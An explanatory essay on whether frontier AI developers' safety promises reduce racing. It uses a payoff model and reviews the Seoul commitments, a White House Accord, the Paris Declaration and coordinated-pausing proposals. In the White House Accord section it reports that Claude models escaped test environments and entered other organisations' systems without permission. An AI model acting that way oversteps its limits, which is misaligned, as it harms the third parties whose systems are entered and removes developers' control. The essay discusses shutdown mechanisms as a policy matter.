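# What AI developers promise one another about safety, and whether it reduces racing and risky scaling

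## Why developers race, and what a promise between them can change

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Scaling means increasing a model's capability, mainly by using more computing power and research effort. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that a developer divides the same chips between serving customers, research that makes models more capable and research that makes them safer, so using more chips for one leaves fewer for the others.

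Scaling becomes risky when capability grows faster than the developer can test, secure and control it. Racing, more narrowly, means scaling faster than a developer otherwise would because of what its rivals do or may do. A company might scale too fast out of optimism or impatience even if it had no rivals, and a competitor's promise would not prevent that.

Direct evidence of racing in this sense is hard to find because nobody can observe the pace a company would have kept without rivals. Most of the available evidence is what people say. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research institute RAND, cites Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who pushed the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks. He described this as necessary to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that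 can substitute for human thought on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Brin's remark shows that he believed there was a race, but not how much slower Google would have gone without one.

Rival developers can make one another promises, and these fall into five kinds:

- A pace promise is a promise to slow, cap or pause development under stated conditions. Two shopkeepers on the same street who agree to close on Sundays, each for as long as the other does, have made one.
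- A response promise commits a party to act when someone attacks another party, by warning, technical help or action against the attacker. Neighbours do this when they agree to come round if the other's burglar alarm goes off.
- A non-interference promise rules out sabotaging, breaking into, stealing from or cutting off another party. Two market traders on one power supply might agree that neither will ever unplug the other's fridge.
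- A sharing promise divides the gains. Colleagues who buy lottery tickets separately and agree to split any winnings have made this kind.
- A disclosure promise opens a party's work to rivals or inspectors. In a drought, two households that suspect each other of watering the lawn could agree to read each other's meters.

A provision, or clause, is one specific promise within an agreement, and one agreement can hold several kinds.

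### Two developers and one choice

A small numerical model shows the obstacles such promises face. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any company's prospects or the real chance of a disaster.

Two developers each choose to hold back or speed up, without knowing what the other will do. The winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0, but if there is a disaster, each loses 100 and nobody gets the prize. If both make the same choice, each has a 0.5 chance of winning. If only one speeds up, its chance is 0.8 and the other's is 0.2. The chance of disaster is 0.05 if both hold back, 0.15 if one speeds up, and 0.30 if both do.

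A developer's payoff is the chance of no disaster, times its chance of winning, times 100, minus the chance of disaster times 100.

- Both hold back: 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 47.5 − 5 = 42.5 each.
- One speeds up: 0.85 × 0.8 × 100 − 15 = 68 − 15 = 53 for the fast developer, and 0.85 × 0.2 × 100 − 15 = 17 − 15 = 2 for the slow one.
- Both speed up: 0.70 × 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 35 − 30 = 5 each.

| A developer's own choice | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival speeds up |
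|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 42.5 | 2 |
| Speed up | 53 | 5 |

If its rival holds back, a developer gets 53 points by speeding up and 42.5 by holding back. If the rival speeds up, the developer gets 5 points by speeding up and 2 by holding back. Each developer therefore does better by speeding up whatever the other does, so both end up with 5 points, although each would get 42.5 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The temptation is the 10.5 points a developer gains by speeding up while its rival holds back.

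The margin in the right-hand column is much smaller, only 3 points. If the chance of disaster with two fast developers were 0.33 instead of 0.30, speeding up against a fast rival would yield 0.5 points, and standing aside, which yields 2, would be the better reply. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only for some numbers, and anyone who calls the real race one is making a claim about its actual payoffs and risks.

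Speeding up raises a developer's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8. At the original 5 percent danger, that increase is worth 28.5 points, all taken from the rival. But speeding up also adds ten percentage points of danger. The fast developer loses 18 points from this, more than the slow one's 12, because the likely winner has more to lose. The fast developer therefore gains 28.5 minus 18, or 10.5 points, and ignores its rival's 12-point loss. If it had to count that loss, the total would be −1.5 and speeding up would no longer be worthwhile.

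Gan finds the same two forces in a much more detailed model. Three companies choose how much of their computing power to give to capability research during an 18-month "takeoff" that ends with AI better than human scientists in every domain. Racing companies give it 50 percent and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If the prize no longer depends on speed, they give it 0.33 percent and the chance falls to 12 percent. If the contest stays but each company takes full account of the hazard its own research adds, they give it 3.1 percent and the chance is 33 percent. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they give it 0.06 percent and the chance is 6 percent. In this model, companies race heavily only when both forces are present. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the strength of the contest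 so that companies would choose 50 percent. The results therefore illustrate how the two forces could produce racing, but do not measure how strong the effect is in reality.

### When one fast developer is dangerous enough

Now suppose developers come to believe that the chance of disaster when exactly one of them speeds up, d, is higher than 0.15, while every other number stays the same. The fast developer then gets 80 × (1 − d) − 100 × d, or 80 − 180d, which drops below the 42.5 points for holding back once d passes about 0.21. At d = 0.25, a developer that speeds up alone gets 35 points, 7.5 fewer than for holding back, so it no longer gains by cheating.

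That does not by itself end the race. The slow developer's payoff, 20 − 120d, has also fallen, to −10, while speeding up against a fast rival still yields 5. Each developer now wants to do whatever the other does. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to hold back if it is confident the other will.

Holding back is the better choice for a developer only if it thinks the probability that its rival will also hold back is more than two-thirds. If that probability is q, the expected payoff is 42.5q − 10(1 − q) from holding back and 35q + 5(1 − q) from speeding up, and the two are equal at q = 2/3. A developer that puts the probability at 60 percent will therefore race, even though neither side would gain by speeding up while the other held back.

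Some executives talk as if this were their situation. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also advocate a joint pause, since a payoff of 42.5 is better than 5 in either game. The two games differ in whether a developer would stay paused once it was sure that its rivals had paused, and an answer at a conference can't settle that.

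In the model of *Racing to Ruin*, two firms each decide when to stop developing for good. When the risk is low relative to the profit from further scaling, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms adjust their speed at every moment. Safety work advances at its own steady rate, and disaster is possible whenever the leading firm is ahead of it. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium (a pattern in which neither firm gains by changing course alone). At middling risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is. The small model goes through the same stages. It is a prisoner's dilemma at d = 0.15 and an assurance game at d = 0.25, and if the chance of disaster with two fast developers also rose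 above 0.40, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion. It describes a "suicide region" in which competitive pressure drives firms to invest and deploy as quickly as possible even though they expect to end up worse off. Much of the disagreement seems to come from what happens to the loser. In the paper, the winner takes nearly everything and the follower faces "certain doom", whereas the loser in the small model gets nothing. If the loser in the small model instead loses 100 points, as much as in a disaster, then at d = 0.25 a developer gets 20 points by speeding up alone and −5 under mutual restraint. The temptation to speed up returns, at 25 points, and lasts until d reaches about 0.41. Alarm about the technology therefore calms the race only among developers that do not fear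 a rival's victory about as much as a disaster.

### What a promise has to do in each game

In the assurance game, a promise can work simply because the rival believes it. It has to raise the rival's confidence above two-thirds, after which keeping the promise is in each developer's own interest.

In the prisoner's dilemma, trust alone does harm, if anything. A developer gains 10.5 by speeding up if its rival holds back, but only 3 if its rival speeds up too. To help, a promise has to change the payoffs. Suppose an agreement fines a developer 11 points for speeding up while the other holds back. Speeding up alone now pays 42, slightly less than the 42.5 each developer gets when both hold back. The dilemma becomes an assurance game, but each developer must still be about 86 percent sure that the other will hold back before it does so itself. A fine of 20 points lowers that threshold to 24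 percent. Penalties and trust can therefore substitute for each other to a considerable degree.

The five kinds of promise relate to this arithmetic in different ways. A pace promise covers the choice itself, but something else has to make it worth keeping. Sharing narrows the gap between the 100 and the 0. Disclosure changes q. Response and non-interference promises don't obviously change anything in the table. If they slow anyone down, they must do so indirectly, for example because a party that breaks the agreement's safety terms loses the protection these promises give.

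In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield set out much of this reasoning in words, three years after Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled how the prize for arriving first can weaken safety. The 2019 paper lists five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate: more trust that the others will, a larger gain from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss for a developer that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for one that exploits a cooperator, and a worse outcome when nobody cooperates. Trust is q, and the other four factors are the four cells of the table.

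### RAND's version, with countries

The RAND model has two countries as players, and Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices. Each country chooses either a baseline strategy or an accelerated one that gives less weight to risk. They choose once, at the same time, and exactly one country develops AGI. That country receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one has a probability x, below one half, of winning the race; otherwise the odds are even. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost c.

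When the other country holds to the baseline, a country's payoff is (1 − x)A + xB − c if it accelerates and 0.5A + 0.5B if it holds back. The difference is (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the reward for going faster, (0.5 − x)(A − B), exceeds the cost c. If c is larger, it is what the RAND researchers call a coordination game, with the same structure as the assurance game above. With the small model's prize and odds (A = 100, B = 0, x = 0.2), the reward is 30, so the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game when c passes 30.

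The cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so once a rival has accelerated, joining in improves a country's odds at no further cost. No value of c, however large, makes it sensible to hold back against a racing rival. The high-risk region that Fudenberg and Koh found, where only pacing survives, therefore cannot occur in this set-up. Abraham and colleagues list the fixed cost among the assumptions that later work might change.

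They also let the game run over many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries meanwhile earn interim returns on ordinary AI: C each if both hold to the baseline, D each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country fixes its strategy at the outset, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

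With a reward of 30 and a cost of 20, restraint has to earn over 10 points a round more than accelerating alone would when p is 0.5, but only a little over 1 point more when p is 0.9. So restraint is hardest to sustain when AGI looks close. The condition is demanding even when AGI looks far off, because it requires C to exceed F, and one would normally expect a country that pulls ahead in ordinary AI to earn more in the meantime.

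The threat of retaliation eases the problem. If each country would respond to a breach by accelerating permanently, restraint can hold, provided that p is high and joint restraint yields more in the meantime than joint racing (C > D). But AGI arrives only once and ends the game, so a country that cheats and wins in the same round is never punished. Retaliation also requires each side to be able to detect the other's cheating.

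### Companies that split their resources between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but slows AGI's arrival. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists teach, the model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first and that unsafe development or deployment of AGI could be catastrophic for everyone.

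When more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, more of the pool goes into speed and the risk of doom rises. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only while their number is below a critical level. Above that level, they expect a loss but still race. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The same thing happens in the small model if the chance of disaster is 0.25 with one fast developer and 0.35 with two. Each developer's payoff is then −2.5 if both race, while a developer that drops out as its rival races gets −10.

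The critical number of firms also matters for policy on computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, it can also lower the risk of doom, because each firm can invest in both speed and safety, but above that number it raises the risk.

The important finding about promises is that when a firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals slow down too. In the small model's prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a rival's restraint makes speeding up more attractive. Gan gives a condition under which either can happen. With three companies, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is more than three times the stake that each company holds regardless of who wins, and by speeding up if it is less. Nobody has measured that ratio, so whether one developer's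 restraint spreads is still an open empirical question.

### What the small model leaves out

It has two players, and findings differ on what happens with more. Polborn (2025), in a solo model from the year before the joint paper, found that two competitors are enough to create the danger and that additional ones make everyone less reckless. In the joint paper, by contrast, firms move faster when there are more of them. In Gan's calibration, two companies give 11 percent of their computing power to capability research, three give 50 percent, and four or five reach the ceiling of 95 percent. Those figures rest on the assumption that adding a company does not itself add hazard. If every new company does add hazard, each may slow down while the total risk still rises.

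The number of developers also affects how far each can rely on a promise. Suppose one defector is enough to restart the race, and a developer needs to be two-thirds confident that every rival will hold back before it does so itself. If it is 90 percent confident in each of four rivals, independently, it is 66 percent confident in all four, just short of what it needs. Some developers may also not sign, and the promise does not bind them.

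The model also reduces development to a single choice, although in practice it proceeds by steps. Gradual progress gives developers repeated chances to watch one another and respond, which should help restraint. It helps less when rivals can't see the steps. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that can keep new capabilities internal for longer before deploying them can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition sometimes leads firms to deploy prematurely and sometimes leads them to wait so they can learn from their rivals' experiments. Firms in the small model have no such reason to wait, because coming second is worth nothing.

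Investors are missing as well, along with customers and revenue. A developer that holds back for a year still has to pay for its chips, and its backers may not wait. This probably makes the real temptation larger than one calculated from the final prize alone, though by how much is anyone's guess. (Gan's model omits customer revenue from the companies' payoffs too.)

Finally, the small model leaves out governments, while RAND's model includes them but has no independent companies. A government can forbid what companies would like to do, or enforce a promise they could not enforce themselves. It can also add to the pressure to race. Abraham and colleagues point to the White House's AI action plan of July 2025, which emphasizes national leadership, and to American export controls meant to keep critical technology from strategic competitors. Even if companies in one country removed every temptation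 to race one another, they might still have a reason to hurry, because a rival abroad has made them no promise.

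## What the existing agreements say, clause by clause

AI companies have made many public promises about safety, but hardly any of them to one another. This matters because whoever receives a promise has grounds to complain if the company breaks it.

A company may simply announce a policy. *AISN #83*, an issue of the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, reports that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each said it would give outside evaluators "employee-like access". If Anthropic dropped the plan, it would embarrass itself but would not break a promise to OpenAI.

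Several companies may also make the same pledge to a government at the same time without promising one another anything. In an agreement between firms, each firm has obligations to the others, so a breach by one gives the rest a grievance and often a reason to stop keeping their own commitments.

A pledge to a government could still slow a race. In the assurance game, a developer holds back once it is confident enough that its rival will too, and the rival's promise to a president may give it that confidence as well as a promise to a competitor would. But the pledge would have to be about pace, and rivals would have to be able to see whether the company was keeping it.

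### Seoul in 2024 and the Frontier Model Forum in 2025

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are pledges that sixteen companies each made to governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

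That undertaking is closer to a promise about pace than any clause in the later texts. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has reached them, so a company that wants to speed up can set them high. A company that sets them low and stops has no assurance that others will stop too. In the small model, a developer that holds back alone gets 2 points while its rival gets 53.

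The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI. This agreement is between the developers themselves. However, the Forum described its purpose as making sharing easier, not requiring it, and the announcement included no deadline for reporting and no penalty for withholding information.

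A company that warns others about a new way to attack models loses little and helps everyone who receives the warning. Reporting a dangerous new capability is more awkward because it also shows rivals how far the company has got. They might respond by being more cautious or by adding more chips. Either way, the agreement doesn't limit what a member may build.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. The text is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to police itself* (2026).

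It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", in the wording that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces. The duties that follow accordingly point inward. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of controls:

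- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

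Business Standard points out that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and has a good deal of say over how it is tested.

An audit's effect on racing depends mostly on who reads the results. The auditors report to the company's own board, and the Accord does not require the company to share their findings with the other signatories. Anthropic would learn nothing from an audit of OpenAI unless OpenAI chose to share it, so the audit could not give Anthropic the two-thirds confidence it needs to hold back in the assurance game. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the Accord should make people more confident that each lab's technology will work as intended. Perhaps it should, but a model developed in a race can also work as intended.

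The first layer also requires each company to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The signatories had a recent reason to include this, because Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents of their own.

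Read literally, this clause protects everyone, including rivals, but only from accidents. If a company deliberately used a model to break into a competitor's servers, it would be committing a crime but not breaching the clause, because the model would be doing what its owner intended. The phrase "in unintended ways" probably applies to more than the word "access". Otherwise the clause would ban all hacking, including the authorised security tests in which developers have their models attack systems on purpose.

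The signatories' only obligation to one another is to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They did not specify how often they will meet, who calls the meetings or what happens if one of them stays away. The Center for AI Safety finds little in the four layers that goes further than the companies' existing commitments, but thinks the meetings could be the most important part if they let rivals discuss safety without breaching competition law. A lawsuit already accuses four of the companies of agreeing to slow down.

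The Accord is voluntary. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, a legal commentary, notes that it contains no penalties, supervising agency or certification process. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a senior post on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that it was "no substitute for hard law".

Londono (2026) argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, that public commitments could allow the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection and competition agency, to act against firms that break them. In the small model, an expected penalty above 10.5 points deters a developer from speeding up alone. If the agency had a one-in-ten chance of catching and punishing a breach, the penalty would have to exceed 105 points, which is more than the whole prize.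 The agency could also punish only breaches, and a company that doubled the size of its next training run would not breach the Accord if the monitoring, the auditor and the board committee were all in place.

### The December milestones

On 3 December 2026 administration officials met the signatories to discuss how to carry out the Accord. The White House listed Elon Musk's company as SpaceX this time, not xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the resulting dates. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting their internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review its compliance.

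With these dates, outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but they still can't tell much about what the auditor does. The minimum standards are also "internal", and the published milestones don't require them to be the same at every company.

Robinson said in October that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". The deadline for hiring auditors is about thirteen weeks after the signing, and the deadline for minimum standards is nearly eighteen weeks after it. If he is right, a company could release a new generation before any outsider had examined its controls under the Accord.

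Suppose, though, that the controls work well and halve every chance of disaster in the small model, whatever speed a developer chooses. Two racing developers would then face a 15 percent chance of disaster instead of 30 percent, and each could expect 27.5 points instead of 5. But the temptation to speed up would nearly double, from 10.5 points to 20.25, because speeding up would be less dangerous.

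In the assurance game, where one developer speeding up alone creates a 25 percent danger, the same controls could do harm. Once they halve that danger, a developer gets 57.5 points for speeding up alone and 46.25 if both hold back, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Two developers that had trusted each other to hold back would now race, raising the danger from 5 percent to 15 percent.

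The calculation assumes that controls cost nothing and cause no delay. If a company had to stop training until it had fixed the problems its auditor found, the controls would slow it down directly, and probably slow a hasty developer most. The signatories promised to remedy problems, but not to stop work in the meantime.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, six weeks after the Accord, governments and companies signed a longer text at a meeting that President Macron hosted in Paris. The official list in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) includes nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia) and nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom).

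Press counts differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* both give six countries and ten companies, and Stanciuc's ten include Sakana AI, which is not on the Dutch list. The declaration remains open to new endorsements, which may explain the extra governments, though not the missing company. (The French presidency published the text as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).)

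The official list does not include Google, Meta, xAI, any Chinese developer, or the American or Chinese government. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the Accord and the declaration. Several of the other companies are far from the frontier. Synthesia, for instance, makes videos with AI presenters.

The most concrete promise concerns shutdown. Developers commit to install fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down the models within their control, including during training and internal use, and the text gives "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples. Two leading developers have signed this text, but they have not agreed when to use the mechanisms. The mechanisms are still worth having, since a company that cannot stop a model safely cannot keep a promise to pause. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc notes that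 it sets no shared risk limits.

The wording on outside evaluation is softer. Developers are to support testing by qualified independent evaluators where appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already admits a few evaluators could sign this without changing what it does.

They also commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. All signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for material such as test methods and results. Because rivals could read this material, it could build more trust between developers than the Accord's audits do. But it would show what a model can do rather than how quickly its successor is being developed, and each signatory would presumably decide for itself which findings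 were sensitive.

The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise. This clause may prove less strict than it sounds, because what it requires of a company depends on which authorities count and what standards they have set. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and the Accord they signed at the White House created no new regulatory requirements.

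The part about emergencies comes closest to a promise of mutual help. Governments, researchers and developers say they are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning, and they call rapid alert systems essential in order "to formulate collective responses to emerging threats". That phrase describes what the alerts are for and commits nobody to respond. In the next paragraph, the signatories only recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents, including between AI companies, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so they have not yet agreed that there should be one.

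Two of the governments' own undertakings also bear on racing. They commit to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels, which could help expose a broken promise, since a company's employees are often the only people who know about it. They also recognise the need for legal frameworks to settle who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, though so far they have done no more than recognise it. Liability could make a developer take account of the harm that its speed does to a rival, at least if a disaster would leave someone to sue and someone able to pay. In the small model, taking account of that harm is enough to remove the temptation.

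A similar idea appears in the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch. The principles are not meant to shape a future regulatory system.

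### The talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Three of the leading developers have been discussing more substantial cooperation. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) dates their working-group meetings back to July. It also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the main labs must set up a standards body even if the American government does not support one.

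Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It is modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers. Unnamed people quoted in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* said the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

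李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relays more details from that report. The authority would support outside testing of models before deployment, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, accredit auditors, and settle how labs should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. That last task could affect the pace of development. If it extended to the Seoul thresholds, the three companies might share one definition of intolerable risk instead of using three. This is speculation, as none of the reported functions includes a limit on speed.

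The comparison with FINRA also makes the plan look stronger than it is. FINRA can fine and expel its members, and expulsion is a serious penalty because American law generally requires a broker that deals with the public to belong. Membership in the AI authority would be voluntary, so a member that disliked a ruling could leave and keep training models.

It is also uncertain which developers the authority would cover. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, although the authority's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the authority would become a barrier to competitors, especially open-model developers. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was also sceptical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by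 creating another organisation.

### What nobody has promised

The table compares the four signed texts on the five kinds of promise. "Specific" means an outsider could check whether a company kept its promise, and "vague" means the text mentions the subject but gives outsiders little to check.

| Text | Pace | Response | Non-interference | Sharing the gains | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
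| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Vague | Absent | Absent | Absent | Specific |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Absent | Vague | Absent | Absent | Vague |
| White House Accord, September 2026, with its December milestones | Absent | Absent | Vague | Absent | Specific |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Absent | Vague | Absent | Absent | Vague |

Both "specific" entries are for disclosure, the easiest kind of promise to make alone. A company can publish a framework or hire an auditor without waiting for its rivals, and it loses little if they don't follow. It loses far more if it alone keeps a promise to slow down.

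None of the four texts, as published, obliges one developer to defend another. A company under attack might get a warning through the Forum and perhaps, one day, through the alert systems the Paris signatories have in mind, but it could not demand engineers, computing power or action against the attacker.

No developer has promised not to interfere with the others. The Accord's clause on hacking covers models that get out of control, and no clause forbids a signatory to steal a rival's model, sabotage its training or cut off its supplies. Nvidia signed the Accord alongside companies that depend on its chips, and it could refuse to sell to any of them without violating the agreement. Ordinary law covers theft and sabotage, but it does not generally require a supplier to keep supplying. Private contracts may contain further promises.

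Finally, none of the agreements limits how fast a developer can move. They set no ceiling on computing power, no minimum interval between models and no event that would require all the signatories to stop together. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced systems, and both Altman and Musk quickly embraced it. Seventeen days later, Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the Accord, which contains no promise to slow down.

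## Promises to slow down or pause if others do

Developers drafting a promise to slow down or pause have to decide what triggers it, what work must stop and for how long, who decides when work resumes, and what releases a party from the promise. "We will slow down if the others do" specifies almost none of this.

How much a promise to pause reduces racing depends heavily on which activities it covers, because developers build a model in stages. Pretraining, usually the longest and most expensive stage, gives a model its basic abilities by having it predict huge amounts of text. Reinforcement learning (RL) then rewards it for doing tasks well. The company can use the model internally, often for research on the next one, before selling access to it. A developer that pauses only its releases loses revenue, but it can keep improving its models, and its rivals can't see by how much.

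### Coordinated pausing

The most detailed design comes from Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to those already in use, and publishes no related research.
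3. The developer or a third party tells the other developers, who do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes once the models reach a safety threshold, which might have to be stricter than the threshold that set off the pause.

Without the third step, a developer that tested honestly and found a danger would stop and fall behind rivals that carried on. If everyone stops, their relative positions stay roughly the same. Each developer also has a reason to care about its rivals' safety work, since one developer's failed test would halt training for all of them.

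But developers could also use a shared pause to hurt rivals. Alaga and Schuett worry that a leader might trigger one dishonestly to delay its competitors, and that a developer lagging behind might do so to catch up. They hope that transparent tests and whistleblowers would make this risky. They also leave open how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause and which models count as similar. When a rival's model fails a safety test, a developer has a strong incentive to argue that its own model is built differently.

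The pause has no fixed length. If developers kept improving their algorithms during it, all the improvements could take effect at once when large training runs restarted. A rule that stops only the large runs might therefore delay a jump in capability without making it smaller.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme:

| Version | What makes developers pause | Who checks | Who decides on resumption |
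|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody formally, though employees may speak out | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Contracts with one shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | Law | A regulator | A regulator |

After a joint pause, developers whose models passed their evaluations will want to restart first, and once one restarts, the others have less reason to wait. A shared auditor or a regulator can let everyone restart at the same time. Alaga and Schuett think a shared auditor is the best compromise between what would help and what developers might accept, and that legal requirements should eventually follow.

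A developer can also break a contract and pay the penalty, so Alaga and Schuett suggested tying penalties to revenue. They doubted that frontier developers would sign a binding agreement, and none has appeared in the three years since. They also said they had no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits. In a survey of 51 experts that they cited, 93 percent agreed that AGI labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but that is easy to agree to when nobody has defined "sufficiently."

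On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested different triggers, using thresholds that combine perplexity with other tests, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and OpenAI will publish its own figures. Companies can compare perplexity more easily than judgments about danger, provided they all measure it on the same text. But a model could get much better at planning a cyberattack while its perplexity barely changed.

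In *How to pace the US frontier*, the forecasting group AI Futures prefers a limit on risk itself, such as a 1 percent monthly chance of an existential catastrophe, enforced by outside assessors. Such a limit is closer to what people care about, but assessors would struggle to defend their risk estimates, and the group concedes that the policy may be hard to carry out well.

### Why a promise to match can hold

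Real developers build one generation of AI systems after another, so we can treat the payoffs in the small model as those of a single generation. A developer gives the next generation's payoffs a weight of w relative to this generation's. At w = 0.9, 10 points in the next generation are worth 9 now, and 10 points in the one after that are worth 8.1.

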